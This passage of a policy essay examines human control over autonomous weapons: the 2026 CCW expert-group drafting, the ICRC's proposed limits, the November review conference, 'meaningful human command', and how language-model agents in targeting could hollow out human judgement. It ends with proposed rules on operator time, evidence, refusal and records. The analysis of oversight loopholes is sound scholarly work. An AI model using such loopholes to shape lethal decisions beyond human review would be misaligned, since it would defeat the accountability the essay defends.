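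A lawyer could argue that a pace of forty an hour isn't "appropriate", but a commander under rocket fire could reply that it is, and might be right. The rule is flexible enough to apply to both a warship and a town, which also makes it hard to name a pace that would violate it.

### Control over effects

During the September 2026 talks, the ICRC's representative told delegates that the law of war does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). Washington agrees on this point, which campaigners sometimes miss.

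The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes firm limits through two rules that go beyond existing law. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC worries that such weapons could endanger wounded and surrendering soldiers, and that police forces would acquire them even though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

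The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus may be a military objective only while it carries soldiers. The ICRC says the rule would prevent a strike on such a bus after it had gone back to carrying passengers.

Under these limits, the targets of the forty attacks would matter much more than the pace. The limits could allow forty strikes on radars but would rule out forty strikes on flatbed trucks. An inspector could check this from a list of targets without guessing what the operator was thinking. The drawback is that the weapon could not attack a truck on its own even when the truck was full of rockets.

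Both rules have a loophole, though, because they apply to autonomous weapons, and a weapon that needs a person's approval for each attack isn't one. A military that wanted to attack trucks, or people, could avoid the rules by having an operator press a button to approve each attack. The less thought the operator gives to each approval, the more the weapon resembles the kind the ICRC wants to restrict, but the rules would still not cover it.

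### Three years of drafting

Governments have discussed these weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked their expert group to write "elements" of a possible agreement.

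The group's draft of December 2025 was fairly demanding. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (the initials stand for the Group of Governmental Experts and lethal autonomous weapon systems) stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for weapons to comply with the law. It listed ways for states to provide it:

- a person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command
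- those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it makes autonomously
- the system can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention
- people can deactivate it in time, or it can disable itself
- the weapon operates only within a defined perimeter and against military objects

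The draft also asked states to prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible", which is close to the problem of the forty attacks. A state that never checked whether its operators refused any attacks would struggle to show that it had tried. But this part of the draft said only what states "should" do, and the draft's limit on the number of attacks covered only those the weapon undertook autonomously. A lawyer could argue that the limit applied to none of the forty attacks because the operator had approved each one.

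In September the chair changed the phrase "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", and delegates argued about the new order for hours. Israel had objected that people could easily read the old phrase as continuous supervision of the weapon. It wanted wording that allowed people to exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom argued that control by humans is only one kind of control, and that the judgement must stay human. Portugal wanted control itself to be inherently human. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text still made clear that humans exercised the control.

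Under the British reading, a map boundary in the software is a form of control, even though nobody acts while the drone flies. That is partly sensible, since a boundary may protect a village better than a tired operator does. But Bangladesh's delegate warned that allowing people to exercise control "indirectly" could reduce their part to something remote or procedural, which fairly describes the forty approvals.

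Another proposed phrase would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds and nobody could usefully intervene. Singapore is right about missiles, but that doesn't make the rule impossible for a drone that circles a town for an hour. The group could have written an exception for air defence instead of dropping the idea for all weapons.

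Delegates also disagreed about whether the listed measures were compulsory. The ICRC called them a minimum and noted that they required little, since they set no maximum area or time. Canada did not consider states obliged to meet all of them together. Bangladesh complained that wording like "can limit" risked making safeguards optional.

### What the group adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, later summarised the elements for governments, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and they specify how people exercise that control and judgement.

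According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and the design and development of weapons. It also narrowed the applicable law from all international law to the law of war. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States. By contrast, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution from the previous December, had affirmed that human rights law also applies to these weapons.

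Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye's delegate said that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and does not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript of the last day. Other states may read the phrase more strictly, but the text isn't binding on any of them.

The chair's explanation of which weapons the elements cover is more helpful for the forty attacks. He recorded that coverage depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. So if the drone has a mode in which it attacks without approval, the elements cover it even while an operator approves every attack. This closes part of the loophole in the ICRC's approach, but the elements still wouldn't cover a drone built so that it can never fire without an operator's click.

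If the elements do cover the drone, the operator probably satisfies them. A commander might have decided before the mission that attacking this type of target in this area would be lawful. On Israel's or Türkiye's reading, that decision supplies the human judgement, and the approvals go beyond what is required. On Bangladesh's reading, the approvals are merely procedural, and the commander would have to show that somebody judged the circumstances in which the weapon used force. Removing traceability makes that dispute harder to settle, because an investigator has less basis for demanding a record of what the operator saw.

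### The November conference

The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. By then the argument was less about what a standard should require than about whether it should be binding.

The number of states seeking a treaty had grown. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 that supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's voting members, a little over half. Austria said in the preparatory meeting that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted governments to finish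 within a year.

Russia wanted the discussions to continue but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting that human control is important to compliance with the law, and that each state should decide what form that control takes. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported in September that the United States also preferred national guidelines to binding rules. The United States had also sought flexibility in the wording on human judgement. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

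The conference compromised on a mandate to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate" one, according to a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group now has two years to develop the instrument. It will also recommend the instrument's legal form, and a binding protocol remains possible, according to A News.

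Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted it and pointed to a resolution from the month before, in which 163 states had called for negotiations. That vote took place in a General Assembly committee, where no single state has a veto. Supporters could try to write a stricter treaty outside the convention, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined, and their operators are among those it is meant to restrain.

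### Command instead of control

Some military researchers think control is the wrong idea. Hepworth and colleagues argue that it assumes a machine that can do little alone and a person who micromanages it. They say that as weapons become more capable, insisting on control gives up the advantages that made them worth buying. They propose "meaningful human command" instead.

Their model is mission command, which began in the Prussian army and which most Western forces claim to practise. A leader explains the purpose of an operation, the result they want and the risks they will accept, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. Hepworth and colleagues cite four functions: establishing the intent, assigning roles and responsibilities, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress.

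This has the merit of putting responsibility on the person who made the important decisions. It also makes the forty approvals look odd. If the commander's rules are good enough, an operator who approves everything adds nothing, and the commander could rely on the rules alone. If they aren't, the commander needs an operator who has time to use some judgement. An operator who only presses the button is slower than relying on the rules and provides no check on them.

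But mission command works because subordinates understand the purpose of their orders. A lieutenant who knows that an attack is meant to protect a town will spare its clinic even if her orders don't mention it. A weapon with fixed rules will spare the clinic if the rules cover clinics. Mission command also depends on mutual trust, which Australian doctrine ties to competence at the assigned task. Hepworth and colleagues think several principles of mission command apply to machines only in part. A broad order that would be reasonable to give the lieutenant could therefore be reckless to give the weapon.

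The operator's forty approvals meet this standard if the commander set clear limits and someone is monitoring the operation, but not if nobody has noticed that the operator never refuses. Monitoring is one of the four functions, so a commander who looks only at the number of targets destroyed isn't really exercising command in this sense.

### What stricter control would cost

The complaint that control forfeits the weapon's benefits is partly right, but how much is lost depends on the kind of control. Suppose tests showed that trained operators need three minutes to judge a truck properly. One operator could handle 20 attacks an hour instead of 40. A force could keep the overall rate at 40 by paying for a second operator.

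A launcher that will be gone in forty seconds is a harder case. The operator can't spend three minutes on the decision, and a launcher that gets away can go on to hit people. Russia told the other governments that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does to people the law protects. It gave no figures, but the claim might be true in cases like this.

Limits on area, duration and type of target cause much less delay, because the commander sets them before the weapon takes off. They also work when an enemy jams the radio link and no one can intervene. They rule out some lawful attacks, such as one on a launcher that drives across the boundary. So the objection is strong against constant supervision and a minimum time for every decision, but much weaker against boundaries and time limits.

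### When software interprets the battlefield

All of these standards assume that someone has a reasonably accurate picture of the situation to judge. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Jovana Davidovic (2026) thinks that assumption is failing. She focuses on agents built on language models, which can plan a task, use other software and sensors, check the results and try again. These agents support human decisions, so her argument is about the information people get, not about a weapon's restraint.

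In one of her examples, a commander believes a hostage is in one of several trucks and asks the agent in plain language to find out which. The agent might detect that three cameras picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and give a probable answer. In another, a drone's camera shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request mentions a different number of trucks. Older software would average these reports or discard some, whereas an agent can treat the mismatch itself as important.

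Davidovic identifies four features that make agents useful for this but also worry her: initiative, interpretation, the pursuit of goals through sub-goals, and a memory that changes with experience. A person who sees the resulting picture can still say yes or no, but by then the agent has made the judgements that mattered, about which sensors to trust, what to look for next and when to stop looking. She concludes that some agents, particularly those that combine battlefield data or manage battles, are incompatible with the requirement of context-appropriate human judgement and control.

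One could reply that commanders have always worked from other people's summaries, and that a staff officer also decides which report to believe. But a commander can question the officer and may know from experience that he exaggerates. An agent may draw on thousands of sources and work through them differently each time. Davidovic's argument is based on how agents work and how militaries plan to use them, so it would be worth testing how often operators with access to the raw data can detect an agent's bad interpretation.

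Davidovic quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which calls for AI agents in work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the U.S. military, announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in ordinary language. There is no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's battle-management system, runs on such an agent yet. Davidovic rejects a ban on agents for these tasks as unrealistic.

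If an agent prepared the forty proposals, giving the operator more time might not help, because they could study each picture for ten minutes and still be studying the agent's interpretation. The weapon's restraint might not help either if its last check uses the same combined picture.

### Wording that would settle the case

Diplomats chose words like "appropriate" and "context" so that everyone could agree to them, and for the same reason those words don't settle much. A rule that decided the forty-attacks case would have to be more specific. It might read like this:

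1. **Time.** A commander may not send an operator requests faster than trained operators could reliably judge them in realistic tests.
2. **Information.** The operator must see the evidence for each target, including the original images. They must know what the weapon will check after approval, and what its software takes an approval to mean.
3. **Power to refuse.** The operator may refuse any attack without giving reasons, and the weapon holds fire if it gets no answer.
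4. **Record.** The force must record every approval, every refusal and every attack the weapon blocks. If an operator has refused nothing in 300 requests, a supervisor must test them with proposals they ought to refuse.
5. **Limits.** Before activation, the commander must set the types of target, the area, the duration and the greatest number of attacks. Only a person may extend them.

The figure of 300 is a judgement, and a military could defend a different one. The first rule sets no fixed time per target because a warship takes less time to recognise than a truck. Forty targets an hour gives an operator 90 seconds for each, which would be acceptable if tests showed that operators could judge these targets reliably in a minute, but would breach the rule if they needed three, however experienced the operator was.

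Under the second rule, the operator watching the flatbed truck would have known that the software counted their approval as a positive identification. Original images also partly meet Davidovic's objection, though only for targets a person can recognise by eye.

An operator's formal power to refuse an attack may have little effect if a superior complains about every refusal. The Israeli officers who described Lavender spoke of pressure to produce more targets, and they presumably had the authority to reject a name. A standard can't abolish such pressure, but it can forbid commanders to set quotas for approvals. It should also forbid quotas for refusals, because an operator who has to reject two attacks in every forty will find two to reject, and those may well be lawful.

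An operator watching for enemy radars in an empty stretch of sea might rightly approve 300 attacks in a row, so the fourth rule treats an unbroken run of approvals as a reason to test the operator, not as a breach. The list of attacks that the weapon blocked is just as important, because each attack it was right to block was a mistake by the operator. If the operator in this case has never seen an error, the reason may be that nobody has shown them the list.

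Governments are closest to accepting the fifth rule, since the December draft contained most of it and the ICRC considers such limits normal military practice. This rule can also replace the others when there isn't time for them. A ship's crew can't judge each incoming missile, so the standard would have to exempt them from the first rule. In exchange, the gun should fire only at missiles, only close to the ship, and only while the crew are there to switch it off.

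The rules would also have to cover any weapon whose software proposes the targets, even if it cannot fire without approval. Otherwise, a military could escape them by adding a button for human approval. This requirement goes further than the elements adopted in September. It would cover many targeting decision-support systems, and states that resisted the milder wording would certainly resist it.
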